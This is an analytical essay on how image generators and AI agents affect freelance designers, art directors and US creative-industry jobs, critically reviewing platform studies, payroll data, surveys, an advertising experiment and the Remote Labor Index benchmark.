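A theft in October 2022 provided an unusually clean test of how image generators affect freelance work. Hackers stole and released the image model of NovelAI, whose software drew pictures in the style of Japanese animation. Before then, few people in China could use an image generator, according to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023). Afterwards, anyone could run NovelAI's model at home for almost nothing.

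Zhang and colleagues collected 197,068 orders from Mihuashi, a Chinese site where customers commission artists. They compared full-length drawings of anime characters, which the stolen model drew well, with wallpapers, which they thought it drew badly. They report that the average price of character drawings fell by 64 percent, while orders rose by 121 percent and revenue by 56 percent.

Those three numbers can't all be right. If prices fall to 36 percent of their old level and orders rise to 221 percent, revenue falls to 80 percent of its old level. The researchers read changes in logarithms as percentages, which is roughly accurate only for small changes. Converted properly, their estimates are a 47 percent fall in prices, a 235 percent rise in orders and a 76 percent rise in revenue, which are consistent (0.526 × 3.35 = 1.76).

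This is the strong rise in demand that the hypothetical studio needed. By the same formula, *s*/(1 − *s*), a 47 percent price cut requires about 90 percent more orders to keep revenue steady, and the character artists' orders rose by well over twice that percentage.

The extra customers were mostly private buyers, who wanted a picture for their own use. Zhang and colleagues' estimates for private and commercial orders, combined with their overall estimate, imply that private orders rose by about 103 a week and commercial orders by about 11. Orders for wallpaper, the comparison group, fell by about 26 a week over the same period. That fall inflates the estimated growth in character drawings, and image generators may have contributed to it. Even without the comparison, orders for character drawings rose by about 114 a week.

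Artists who had joined the site before the theft completed 97 percent of the later orders, so newcomers with the software took little of the work. The study's "revenue" is the sum of the lowest prices customers offered, including those for the roughly two-thirds of orders that artists didn't complete. Revenue from completed orders also rose, but the data don't include the hours artists worked to earn it.

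The study also can't show how much of the difference is due to chance, because it has only one kind of drawing on each side of the comparison. Its standard errors are practically zero because there are so few categories, not because the estimate is precise. The rise in orders is still large enough to take seriously, but it is evidence about people who buy portraits of their favourite characters. A company that needs twelve product pictures doesn't order forty because the price has fallen.

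### Why the results differ

| Study | What it counts | Data end | Comparison | Result for image work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Jobs and earnings of each active freelancer | April 2023 | Other occupations, except writing | Jobs −2.1%, earnings −5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Job posts | July 2023 | Data entry, video and audio | −17% |
| Liu and colleagues | Job posts | November 2022 | Work least related to language models | No clear change |
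| Zhang and colleagues | Orders and prices offered | February 2023 | Wallpapers | Orders +235%, prices −47% |

Job posts can fall much faster than jobs per freelancer when some freelancers leave the platform. Suppose every post leads to a job, posts fall by 17 percent, and 13 percent of freelancers leave. Those who remain then have only about 5 percent fewer jobs each, on average, so a study limited to them would understate the loss of work in the whole market.

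Many posts never lead to a job, and Demirci and colleagues found award rates as low as 25 percent. The number of posts can therefore fall more sharply than the number of jobs. For example, if clients fill 250 of 1,000 posts, and the 170 posts that later disappear would have led to only 17 jobs, posts fall by 17 percent but jobs by 7 percent. This is plausible if the clients who turned to image generators were the least committed to hiring.

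The data of Demirci and colleagues end eight months after ChatGPT's release. Chatbots might take data entry work too, which would make the measured loss in design smaller by comparison. Demand for video work may have been growing for unrelated reasons, and that would make the loss look larger. Later Upwork data support this second possibility, since posts for video and animation grew by about a third relative to the whole marketplace between early 2023 and late 2025.

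The Chinese result has the opposite sign because lower prices attracted private customers who could not previously afford a commission. The number of commercial orders barely changed. Most graphic design is commercial, so the platform studies that found losses are a better guide to how automation affects freelance graphic designers.

### Whether skill protected designers

None of six tests by Hui and colleagues showed that better image freelancers were safer from automation. Those with Upwork's "Top Rated" badge lost about as much work as those without it. Those with higher past earnings, more demanding past jobs or better success rates lost more.

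The paper overstates the effect of past earnings. Its earnings variable is on a roughly logarithmic scale, so the estimate means that doubling past earnings added about 0.8 percentage points to the loss of jobs. The text instead says that each additional 1 percent of earnings went with a further 1.1 percent loss, which would mean that a designer who had earned twice as much as another lost most of her work.

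Part of that pattern also arises because busy freelancers had more income to lose than those who had never earned anything. Liu and colleagues make the same point about the freelancers they studied, most of whom earned nothing before ChatGPT. Hui and colleagues observed badges, success rates and hourly rates only in April 2023, a year after DALL-E 2 appeared, so the tools could already have changed them. The results rule out strong protection for established designers, but they are weak evidence that the best designers suffered most.

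Brookings suggests that image generators let weaker freelancers produce work close to that of the best, so clients see less reason to pay extra. Hui and colleagues also raise the possibility that highly rated freelancers kept their prices up while a cheap substitute arrived. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters because a designer can address the second by cutting prices but can't easily stop other people's work from improving.

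Earlier, simpler automation had a different effect. Lysyakov and Viswanathan (2023) studied a design-contest site, where designers compete for a client's commission, after it added an automated logo maker. Lower-tier designers left, while higher-tier ones moved to more complex contests. The logo maker automated only one simple product, so skilled designers could turn to more complex work, but DALL-E 2 and Midjourney could attempt almost any picture, including complicated ones.

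*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) summarises results from Yiu and colleagues (2026), who found that freelancers more exposed to AI moved out of their old fields and bid for higher-value contracts. Specialised skills held some of them back. For example, a retoucher with ten years' practice in one craft has more to give up by changing fields than a generalist.

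In their review *AI and jobs* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues found mild evidence from online platforms that demand for novices is also declining. This is consistent with the Upwork results, because established designers can lose income while newcomers fail to get started. Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, argues that the kind of work matters most, with standardised services in trouble and complex expertise better placed. That fits the logo contests well, but it fits less well with Hui's results, in which designers with a record of more demanding jobs lost more.

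### Freelance design in 2025 and 2026

The newest platform data come from Chin and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Upwork. They compared each category's share of Upwork job posts in the first half of 2026 with its share a year earlier. The last column shows the change as a percentage of the earlier share.

| Upwork category | Share of posts, first half of 2026 | Change in a year, percentage points | Relative change |
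|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.47% | −0.14 | −1% |
| Art and illustration | 1.10% | −0.14 | −11% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.16% | −0.68 | −12% |
| Video and animation | 9.98% | +1.38 | +16% |

Graphic design and illustration each lost the same number of percentage points, but the loss is far more serious for illustration because it is a tenth of the size. Illustrators sell the picture itself, as typesetters once sold set type, while graphic designers sell finished brochures or presentations that contain pictures.

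ChatGPT use supports this explanation. Art and illustration accounted for 5.9 percent of the conversations that Chin and colleagues sampled, more than five times its share of Upwork posts. Graphic design accounted for 2.3 percent, about a fifth of its share of posts. However, the sample includes personal uses, such as making a birthday card, for which people would not have hired an illustrator.

These are shares, so they don't show whether the number of design jobs rose or fell. Upwork posts fell overall in the two years to early 2025, and content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast, so a category that kept its share still lost work.

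Chin and colleagues also looked at posts that ask for AI skills, require AI tools or involve improving AI output. Fixed-price budgets for these posts are about 52 percent higher than for others in the same kind of work and month. The researchers suggest that clients are buying broader projects that combine many capabilities. A higher budget for a bigger project isn't necessarily better pay, but posted hourly rates are higher too. OpenAI sells image generation and Upwork sells access to freelancers, so both companies benefit if people believe that AI and freelancers work well together. The comparison also doesn't show that asking for AI skills raises budgets, because clients who ask for them may simply be richer or more ambitious.

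None of these figures measures how pay for the same piece of work has changed, and freelancers say it has fallen. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025. Of the 11 who worked in design and media, 10 used generative AI and 7 said it was replacing freelance work.

One former graphic designer said the freelancers he knew used to treat $5 as the lowest acceptable price for a logo. They no longer kept to it, and people were charging "one, two, three dollars". He blamed first the inexperienced freelancers who undercut everyone else, then template sites and AI. He had moved to academic writing, but job posts for writing fell by 30 percent after ChatGPT's release in Demirci and colleagues' data.

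AI can also lower the price of freelance work without being used. A freelancer in search and social media marketing told Hasan that clients offer less for a design and explain, "I can do this with AI, too." This claim can lower the price even if the client is wrong. An exposure score based on what software can do would miss the effect, and so would a count of jobs, because the freelancer still gets the commission.

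Hasan calls the result an "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but when competitors and clients have the same tools, everyone's work takes less time and the price falls. For example, a designer who charges $20 for a logo that takes four hours earns $5 an hour. If AI cuts the work to one hour and the price stays the same, she earns $20 an hour. Once competition brings the price down to $3, she earns $3 an hour and needs nearly seven logos to earn the original $20. Productivity experiments usually end before the price changes, so they measure only her initial gain.

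The interviews also show clients doing some of the direction themselves. A graphic designer said that many clients now send her an AI-generated idea as the brief, and she has to redo it. The client has chosen the look before she starts, so she spends more of her time on production. Art directors who hope that cheap production will leave them more direction to do could also lose that work to clients who use image generators.

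Hasan's evidence shows how prices might fall but not how often they do. Only three of the 30 participants described price pressure directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Most of the 30 were students he found through personal networks and Facebook groups. Bangladeshi freelancers also compete in a crowded global market at rates that a designer in London would not accept.

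### From platforms to salaried jobs

All four difference-in-differences studies end by August 2023. They measure the effects of DALL-E 2, early versions of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and the stolen NovelAI model, but not the later GPT Image or Adobe's editing agents. This gap may matter because GPT Image can edit pictures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that customers still needed artists because image generators couldn't make slight changes to a picture on request, and that reason is now much weaker.

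The 2 percent and 17 percent figures reflect software that is more than three years old, so they don't measure AI's effect on designers today. Stronger tools don't necessarily cause larger losses of the same kind, because lower prices can also attract new buyers.

The effects measured on freelance platforms also shrink when applied to staff designers. Hui and colleagues warn that freelance jobs are short and separate, while an employee's job combines many tasks. Suppose a salaried designer spends 30 percent of her time on work that a client might post as a freelance job, such as a banner or a set of icons. If demand for that work falls by 17 percent and nothing else changes, her employer needs about 5 percent less of her time (0.30 × 0.17). That is too little to eliminate her job, but a department of 20 such designers could do without one. The employer might also give her work that it used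 to send to freelancers, in which case the freelancers would lose that work and the number of staff would stay the same.

Evidence from ordinary employment is mixed. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, U.S. companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of junior employees by 13 percent, while effects in Denmark were smaller than 1 percent. Both figures cover many occupations. U.S. employers had fewer graphic designers in May 2025 than a year earlier, but the timing alone doesn't show that this decline is connected to the earlier ones on freelance platforms.

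Most American art directors are self-employed, so a fall in what clients pay freelancers could reach them sooner than it reaches staff designers. But the platform studies measure graphic design, illustration, image editing and 3D modelling, which are mainly production work, and none of their estimates is for art direction. A freelance art director who mostly makes pictures for clients is in much the same position as the illustrators on Upwork. One who runs a campaign and hires the illustrators might gain from lower prices, at least until her own clients ask for a share of the saving.

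## Ruling out other causes of creative job losses

American companies in film, publishing, broadcasting, graphic design and other creative industries have shed more than 200,000 jobs in four years, according to Joseph Politano's *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026). Film and television account for over 100,000 of these and publishing for over 70,000. Politano, who writes an economics newsletter, found comparable stretches only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008. This time there is no general slump, since total US payrolls rose from 158.4 million to 159.3 million in the year to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Much of the loss in film came too early for AI to have caused it, and newspapers are shrinking no faster than they were in the years before. It is harder to judge whether AI caused the losses in graphic design.

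Politano uses industry payrolls, which count everyone a company employs, whatever their job. The film industry's total therefore includes cinema cashiers, and a designer on a supermarket's staff counts under retail. Payrolls also leave out the self-employed and can't separate production roles from direction roles. But they come out monthly, so they show changes sooner than the occupational counts, which average three years of surveys.

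Gioino (2026), in *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout*, made a separate count for Fortune. She found 120,000 jobs lost in film and sound recording, 29,000 in broadcasting and streaming, and 40,000 in publishing. The publishing figure is well below Politano's, partly because it stops in 2025. Richard Florida, the urbanist who coined the term "creative class", told her he wasn't sure Politano's numbers were right. Both counts are large, but their cause is harder to establish. Politano calls it "extremely difficult" to prove how many jobs AI has eliminated. Wilkins (2026) covered the same analysis but left that caution out of the headline, *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*.

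### In-person entertainment as a comparison group

Politano's main evidence for an AI effect is an informal difference-in-differences: every digital subsector lost jobs while in-person entertainment kept growing. Film and sound lost 120,000 jobs over four years, while performing arts and spectator sports gained about 67,000. Because software can imitate a film but not a football match, the gap might measure AI's effect on jobs, provided no other difference between the two groups explains it.

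The pandemic might distort the comparison, since venues closed in 2020 and their later growth could be a slow return to normal. The annual figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Arts, Entertainment, and Recreation*, which include the self-employed, are evidence against this. Performing arts and sports had 920,300 jobs in 2019, 643,500 in 2020 and 984,300 in 2022, so they had already passed their 2019 level before the comparison began. They added another 7 percent by 2025, or about 2.4 percent a year, which is not far from the 1.9 percent a year of the 2010s.

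Film jobs had also been growing at about the same rate as jobs in in-person entertainment. Between 2010 and 2019, jobs in film and sound grew by 16 percent and jobs in performing arts and sports by 18 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Information*. Publishing had a very different trend, because newspapers had been losing staff for decades. Politano's comparison is therefore of some use for film but almost none for publishing. Even film had troubles after 2022 that in-person entertainment did not share.

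The in-person group is also an odd mixture. In 2025 it employed more ushers and ticket takers (32,640) than musicians and singers (21,540), according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Performing Arts, Spectator Sports, and Related Industries*. It includes independent artists and writers, whose work AI can imitate, but leaves out cinemas, which statisticians count under film even though their customers attend in person. Cinemas had 144,400 jobs before the pandemic, 117,600 in October 2022 and 116,900 in February 2026, so selling something in person was evidently not enough to make an industry grow.

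By the time Politano published in September 2026, the in-person group had stopped growing too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Performing Arts, Spectator Sports, and Related Industries* shows its employment falling from 619,400 in April to a preliminary 584,700 in August. Vertical IQ's *Sports Teams and Clubs* reports that jobs at sports teams fell 5.7 percent in the year to June. If stadiums cut staff for unrelated reasons, the gap between the two groups narrows, and AI's apparent harm to film shrinks even if nothing about film has changed.

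### Streaming budgets, strikes and filming abroad

The rival explanations for job losses in film predict losses at different times, so they can be checked against the monthly figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026). Film and video production fell from a peak of 289,100 jobs in October 2022 to 185,200 in February 2026.

| Period | Change in US production jobs | Main event |
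|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to April 2023 | −37,300 | Streaming companies cut budgets |
| April to October 2023 | −47,700 | Writers' and actors' strikes |
| October 2023 to February 2024 | +28,700 | Return to work |
| February 2024 to February 2026 | −47,600 | No major strike |
| Whole period | −103,900 | |

Streaming companies had been losing money as they raced to make new programmes, according to Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026). They then cut production budgets sharply. If those cuts caused the job losses, some losses should have come before the strikes, and more than a third did. In January 2023, when production lost 35,700 jobs, ChatGPT had been public for only two months and no software could yet make a usable film scene. Employment had also peaked at 44,300 jobs above its February 2020 level, so about two-fifths of the later loss only reversed a boom.

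Employment should fall sharply during a strike and then rebound, and it did. But the industry regained only about 60 percent of the jobs it lost between April and October 2023. Some of the remaining losses may be due to continuing budget cuts that were harder to see during the strikes.

AI is a plausible cause of only the 47,600 jobs lost since February 2024, less than half of the total. Axios (2026) lists the end of the streaming boom, mergers and production leaving the United States as other possible causes of those losses. Days of shooting in Los Angeles fell 46 percent, from 36,792 in 2022 to 19,694 in 2025, while production jobs nationwide fell 31 percent. The larger fall in Los Angeles is consistent with work moving away from the city, but these figures don't show whether it went to other states or abroad.

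Higher productivity doesn't by itself show that automation replaced workers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*, the industry's output rose 3.7 percent in 2023 and fell 1.4 percent in 2024, while its use of labour fell 14.8 percent and then 6.5 percent. Over the two years, it produced about 2 percent more with 20 percent less labour. Software that replaced workers would have this effect, but so would filming abroad, if an American studio still booked the sales. The strikes would too, because they stopped people making films while studios could still sell existing ones. Most of the productivity gain came in 2023, when the strikes took place and video generators were still crude.

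Job counts from other countries would help separate these causes. If Canada and Britain gained production jobs as California lost them, filming has moved. If all three lost jobs while releasing as many films as before, automation becomes a much more likely cause.

### Interest rates and independent creators

Higher interest rates make it more expensive to finance a film, a start-up or an advertising campaign. They should reduce creative jobs along with other work that depends on borrowing, and the pressure should ease when rates fall. The Federal Reserve raised rates from March 2022 and began cutting them in September 2024, yet film production lost another 11 percent of its jobs between September 2024 and February 2026. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because films take years to finance. Interior design would be a good test of whether rates explain the losses in graphic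 design. Interior designers depend on people buying and renovating homes, so high rates should hurt them at least as much as graphic designers.

Audiences have also moved from studios and publishers to independent creators on social media. If the work had moved with them, self-employment should have grown to replace the lost payroll jobs, but in film it mostly hasn't. Film and sound jobs, including self-employment, fell by 79,300 between 2022 and 2025, almost as much as the roughly 84,000 payroll jobs lost in production and cinemas alone. However, statisticians may count a comedian who leaves television for her own channel as an independent performer. That would move her into Politano's in-person group and widen the gap even if AI had no effect.

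New York offers some evidence of a shift to self-employment. *NYC's creative workers are increasingly self-employed, report says* (Frishberg, 2026) cites a think tank's finding that the number of self-employed creative workers in the city has grown by 12 percent since 2019, and that they now make up 16.1 percent of its creative workers. Employment in the city's creative industries fell by about 6 percent. The new freelancers would make up for roughly a third of the lost jobs if both figures covered the same people, but the two groups don't match exactly because one figure counts workers by occupation and the other by industry.

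### Why California's losses don't clear AI

Otis College reaches the opposite conclusion from the headlines. California has lost about 114,000 creative jobs since late 2022, and the college says flatly that AI isn't responsible. It relies partly on a shift-share analysis, which divides a change in employment into three parts. If an industry in one state starts with *E* jobs, and *g*, *i* and *r* are the growth rates of all US jobs, of that industry nationally and of that industry in the state, then

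change = *Eg* + *E*(*i* − *g*) + *E*(*r* − *i*).

If a state with 1,000 film jobs loses 25 percent of them while total US employment grows 5 percent and national film employment shrinks 10 percent, the state's loss of 250 jobs can be split into three parts. The national part is +50, the industry part is −150 and the regional part is −150.

Otis College attributes half of California's loss, 57,000 jobs, to conditions in the state, such as high wages and housing costs. It found that the creative sectors most exposed to AI had not fallen furthest behind their counterparts elsewhere.

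This test can't detect the effect most people are worried about. A studio in Texas can buy the same software as one in California, and if AI eliminates jobs in both at the same rate, the loss appears only in the industry part, not the regional one. Otis College has a reasonable case that AI didn't cause the 57,000 losses specific to California, but this test can't show whether AI caused the other 57,000.

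Its second argument is that the creative occupations most exposed to AI have gained jobs. But this group includes software developers and writers as well as artists, so growth in software could hide a loss in design. One of its three exposure measures dates from 2021, before the popular image generators, and another covers only what language models can do. As an art college, Otis also benefits if prospective students believe creative careers are safe. The economist Christos Makridis also found little evidence that artists' jobs or wages suffered after ChatGPT appeared, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026). But ChatGPT produced only text at first, so its release is a poor dividing line for measuring AI's effect on people who make pictures.

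### Print and advertising

If the long decline of print is causing the losses, publishing jobs should keep falling at about the old rate, while an AI effect should speed up the fall. American newspapers employed nearly 458,000 people in June 1990 and about 183,000 in March 2016, according to infoDOCKET's *Employment Trends in Newspaper, Periodical, and Book Publishing & Other Media* (2016). Figures in *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* imply that about 93,000 remained at the end of 2023, a fall of roughly 8 percent a year since 2016. Newspapers then lost about 8 percent of their jobs in 2024 and again in 2025.

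That steady rate is good evidence against a large new cause, but it isn't proof, because an older cause could have weakened just as AI began to reduce jobs. It also provides little evidence about books and magazines, which are part of Politano's publishing total.

Advertising clients have moved their spending from television, radio and print to digital formats that are shorter and cheaper to produce. Otis College links this shift to mergers among the large agencies. If mergers caused the job losses, cuts would occur at the merged firms soon after the deal, in duplicated departments such as finance as well as in design. If AI caused them, the cuts would be concentrated in production roles and would also occur at independent agencies that haven't merged. Industry-wide payroll data can't distinguish these patterns, but staff lists from a few agencies could.

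Mergers and automation can also cause job losses together. An agency group might merge two design studios because software now lets one of them handle both workloads. The resulting job cuts would require both the merger and the software, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage each caused.

### Graphic design before 2022

The recent fall in graphic design jobs looks less unusual over a longer period than it does in Politano's account, which contrasts it with calmer years just before. According to a chart on the data site Voronoi, jobs in American graphic design firms fell 31 percent between 2000 and January 2025, while jobs in interior design firms grew 70 percent. The chart gives no source, so it deserves some caution, but it fits what happened in the wider industry.

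That industry, specialised design services, also covers interior, industrial and fashion design. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* shows that it peaked at 312,900 jobs in 2019, including self-employed workers. It had 294,600 in 2021, 284,800 in 2022 and 270,200 in 2024. Of the 8 percent loss between 2021 and 2024, 40 percent had occurred by 2022, when image generators were only just reaching the public, so they are unlikely to explain all of it. The decline also slowed, from 3.3 percent between 2021 and 2022 to an average of 2.6 percent a year over the next two years.

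Graphic design firms' expenses fell from $6.8 billion in 2003 to $5.4 billion in 2013, according to the Census Bureau's *Expenses for Graphic Design Services, All Establishments, Employer Firms*. They then recovered, and Census Bureau figures show that they rose by a third between 2018 and 2022, to $7.9 billion, well ahead of inflation. Expenses aren't sales, but firms rarely increase their spending this much when their trade is collapsing.

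How we interpret graphic design job losses after 2022 therefore depends on where the earlier trend starts. The field was already in decline when measured from 2000, so some further loss was to be expected. But it may have been stable or growing when measured from 2013, in which case the later losses need a new explanation.

### What employers disclose

Direct evidence of replacement would be an employer stating that it had bought software instead of particular design work. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, came close to saying this in May 2024, when it announced that generative AI was saving it about $10 million a year in marketing, including $6 million on producing images. It named Midjourney, DALL-E and Firefly among its tools. It had also cut its spending on outside marketing suppliers by a quarter.

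Klarna disclosed a figure of $6 million but didn't say how many jobs were affected. The money could include spending on photographers, retouchers, studio hire and licences for stock pictures. If all of it had paid for staff costing $100,000 each, it would represent 60 jobs. Many of those jobs would have been at Klarna's suppliers, so the losses wouldn't appear on its own payroll. Klarna also had reasons to emphasise AI. It was a prominent customer of OpenAI, and it sold shares to the public the following year, when investors would probably reward low costs. The announcement is good evidence that a large client replaced some paid image production with AI, but it gives little idea of how many people lost work.

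Entertainment companies, by contrast, have an incentive to keep quiet about AI. Politano points out that they do so to avoid a public backlash and protect their copyrights. According to Otis College, Netflix told shareholders in early 2026 that its use of AI focused on advertising and merchandising, not on making programmes. The statement would reassure actors and writers, whose unions won limits on AI in 2023. But Netflix has also spent $600 million on InterPositive, an AI filmmaking tool, so its past use is a poor guide to its plans. Many of its graphic designers also probably work in advertising and merchandising, and the statement as reported gives no numbers for them.

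Workers also conceal their use of AI. One video editor told Otis College that admitting it could make them look "expendable". Another said there was no longer a budget for an assistant editor because managers had heard about "these great tools". That sounds like a job lost to software, but the college concludes from the same interviews that AI replaces tasks, not workers. It interviewed just over 20 people, all of whom were still working. The owner of a visual effects company described the reverse, a television production that employed 15 artists to repair AI's output, which wiped out the savings.

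If managers cut the assistant's job because they believed in AI tools that were not yet good, a study that measures AI's effect only from when the tools became good would leave out that loss.

### A checklist applied to graphic design firms

Four checks cover most of the ways in which a before-and-after comparison can mislead.

| Check | Question | Evidence for US graphic design firms |
|---|---|---|
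| Timing | Did losses begin or speed up once clients could use the tools? | Not clearly. Jobs in the wider design industry fell faster in 2022 than on average in the next two years. |
| Earlier trend | Was the industry already shrinking? | Yes since 2000, by about 1.5 percent a year, but spending grew strongly from 2018 to 2022. |
| Comparison group | Did similar work that the tools can't do hold up? | Interior design grew while graphic design shrank, but the two had been diverging long before 2022. |
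| Direct evidence | Did buyers pay for software in place of people? | Some did, including Klarna, and posts for freelance image work fell. Nobody has measured it for design firms. |

Graphic design firms employed 2.3 percent fewer people in July 2026 than a year earlier, according to Vertical IQ's *Graphic Design Services*, which cites Bureau of Labor Statistics data. If the decline of 1.5 percent a year would have continued anyway, new causes could explain only 0.8 percentage points, about a third of the fall. If the industry had stabilised before 2022, new causes could explain all of it.

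That remainder includes the effects of interest rates, clients' budgets and agencies that now do their design in-house, as well as any effect of AI. AI's effect could be larger than the remainder if demand for design would otherwise have grown as spending did before 2022. The number of employed graphic designers fell much more steeply, by 7.7 percent in the year to May 2025, but that figure includes designers at retailers, publishers and other companies, so the checks would have to be repeated for each of those industries. Yearly job counts for design firms from 2013 to 2022 would narrow the range most, because they would show which of the two trends to use.

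## Checking what designers and art directors now do

A survey by Adobe, which sells AI tools, found that designers and art directors use AI most to find ideas at the start of a project and to retouch pictures at the end. They use it much less in between, when they choose among versions, talk to clients and approve the work. This suggests that software is taking over production while people still direct the work. But newer AI systems can also write a brief, set a visual style and check finished work, and there are no good figures on how art directors' hours have changed.

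### An advertisement from brief to delivery

Suppose a drinks company asks an agency for a summer poster campaign. An art director and a copywriter start with the brief and the company's earlier advertising. They may have little time for this. People Adobe interviewed said pitch deadlines had shrunk from weeks to days, and a film director said pitches for commercials had to be ready "within two or three days". A chatbot can summarise the old campaigns in minutes, but someone has to check the summary for accuracy.

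The pair then look for ideas. Adobe surveyed 1,433 people in the US and Britain in April 2026, including 606 creative professionals. Among the American creative professionals, 81.7 percent rated AI as highly capable of helping with brainstorming, and 84.8 percent felt positive about its effect there. These figures reflect opinions rather than recorded use. One creative director uses AI to test whether ideas are original. The team thinks of ideas first, then gives the same brief to the software and starts again if it suggests any of them, which makes the job longer.

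The art director or a designer can then generate mock-ups, instead of sketching them, to show the client what the posters might look like. Rules for the final posters can be stricter. One art director told Adobe that her team could use AI-generated people in storyboards but not in final ads. Another art director's company allowed AI in final work only if its developers had trained it ethically and without infringing copyright. The agency might therefore win the client's approval with a generated picture of friends on a beach, and still hire a photographer and models for the final poster.

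Most of the American professionals still run meetings and photo shoots without AI. In reviews with collaborators, 24.1 percent use generative AI, and 8.1 percent of the photographers among them use it when setting up cameras and lights. The photographers use it much more after the shoot, when 57.6 percent make substantial use of it to remove distracting background elements, 50 percent to combine images and 45.1 percent to retouch colour and tone. The photographers' percentages are less precise because they are only some of the 403 Americans in this group. If 100 photographers answered, for example, a figure of 50 percent could be wrong by about 10 points either way.

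A production artist then adapts the poster to different sizes and checks the files. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, trained evaluators to look for faults common in AI work. These include unreadable text, objects that change from one file to the next, and images made of pixels when the client needs vector graphics, which stay sharp at any size. Images of a bottle with a printed label could have all three.

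Someone also has to establish where each image came from. In Adobe's survey, 56.7 percent of British professionals were concerned about infringing copyright or trademarks when they use AI output. A generated image of a bottle could pass every visual check and still be unusable because the bottle closely resembles a competitor's.

Clients may skip the agency for smaller jobs. Several people told Adobe they were making fewer social media posts because some clients now generated their own and settled for acceptable results. These clients write the brief, operate the tool and approve the picture without a designer or art director.

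Interviews like these show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. Adobe also gains if agencies believe they need software to meet shorter deadlines. Clients may be shortening deadlines for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Concept art for a game

The look of a game often starts as text. *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration* (2026), a study of how writers and visual designers work together, divides the early stages into three phases: a writer invents the world and its characters, the writer describes them in a detailed document, and a visual designer uses the document to draw the first concept art.

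Concept designers develop these drawings with an art director. *AIdeation* (2025), which includes interviews with 12 professional environment designers, describes how designers first explore ideas freely, then turn the approved ones into detailed specifications. Other teams build computer models or physical sets from those specifications, so the final drawings have to be precise as well as attractive.

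Image generators fit the exploratory phase best, because a picture with wrong details can still suggest a mood or a shape. *Generative AI in Game Development* (2025), a review of interview studies and similar research, describes a survey by Alharthi in which 42 people in the industry named finding ideas, making assets and programming as the main uses of generative AI. It also describes developers who tried to use image and 3D generators for a whole production and got high-quality concept art but struggled to get usable 3D models.

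A painting of a castle shows one side of it, but a player can walk round the back, so a 3D artist has to decide what is there. The artist also has to keep the model simple enough to run smoothly and make sure the doors open. If the art director can approve a new castle painting every ten minutes, the 3D artists may be unable to keep up.

This gap has probably narrowed since 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a model, released in November 2026, that builds interactive 3D worlds. The vendor's description doesn't show how much repair a studio's artists would have to do.

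For an early study, *An Adapt-or-Die Type of Situation* (2023), researchers interviewed game professionals about image generators. They planned hour-long conversations about people's everyday tasks, how often they used the tools and what effect they expected. Interviewing the same people again now would give much better evidence of how tasks have changed than interviewing new people, because people's memories of how they worked in 2022 are unreliable.

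### An experiment with AI partners

The best evidence on how AI changes the making of ads comes from Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*. They recruited 2,234 Americans online and gave them 40 minutes to make as many good ads as they could for a think tank's annual report. They randomly assigned 976 participants to work with another person and 1,258 to work with an AI agent. The agent could chat, write and edit the text, choose stock photographs and generate new pictures with DALL-E 3. It could do everything a human partner could except submit an ad.

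Participants with an AI partner submitted 50 percent more ads each, sent 56 percent more messages, and made 73 percent fewer direct edits to the text. A typical exchange began with someone asking the agent to generate a picture of a professional-looking person at a desk.

The 50 percent figure measures the gain in ads per person, which is easy to misread because the human-only teams have two people and the human-AI teams have one. If two people working together make eight ads, or four each, a person with an AI partner makes six. Replacing one of the two people with an agent therefore gives a quarter fewer ads for half the human labour. If the firm keeps both people and gives each an agent, it can make twelve ads, or the original eight with a third less human labour.

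Ju and Aral acknowledge that their experiment had no group of people working alone. Someone without a partner might also have made more than four ads in 40 minutes, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from avoiding discussion with another person.

A separate group of people rated the ads on a seven-point scale, and those made with AI scored 0.32 points higher for text but 0.14 points lower for images. Ju and Aral suggest that the agent was poor at judging which pictures would appeal, which is an art director's skill more than a production artist's. They then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them nearly 5 million times. Ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well.

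The AI-assisted ads also had more similar text, especially when participants left more of the writing to the agent. This gives some support to the creative director's originality test, although the researchers did not measure how similar the pictures were.

Participants behaved a little like directors, since they gave more instructions and did less of the work by hand. But the change was smaller than one might infer from the 73 percent fall in edits. The AI wrote 58 percent of the text in its teams, compared with an average of 50 percent for each partner in a human pair. The participants also weren't professional designers and had no client to satisfy. The study dates from October 2024, when image generators were much worse at following corrections, so the weakness in pictures may since have shrunk or disappeared.

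### What AI agents can complete alone

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an AI agent can complete a freelance project without help. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, each with a client's brief, any files the freelancer needed and the finished work. The projects cover graphic design, logos, illustration, presentations and game art, as well as architecture, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

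Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if most of them judge that a reasonable client would accept its version and that it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's.

| Published | Best AI agent or model | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% (about 6 of 240) |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% (about 10) |
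| Later in 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% (about 38) |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% (about 99) |

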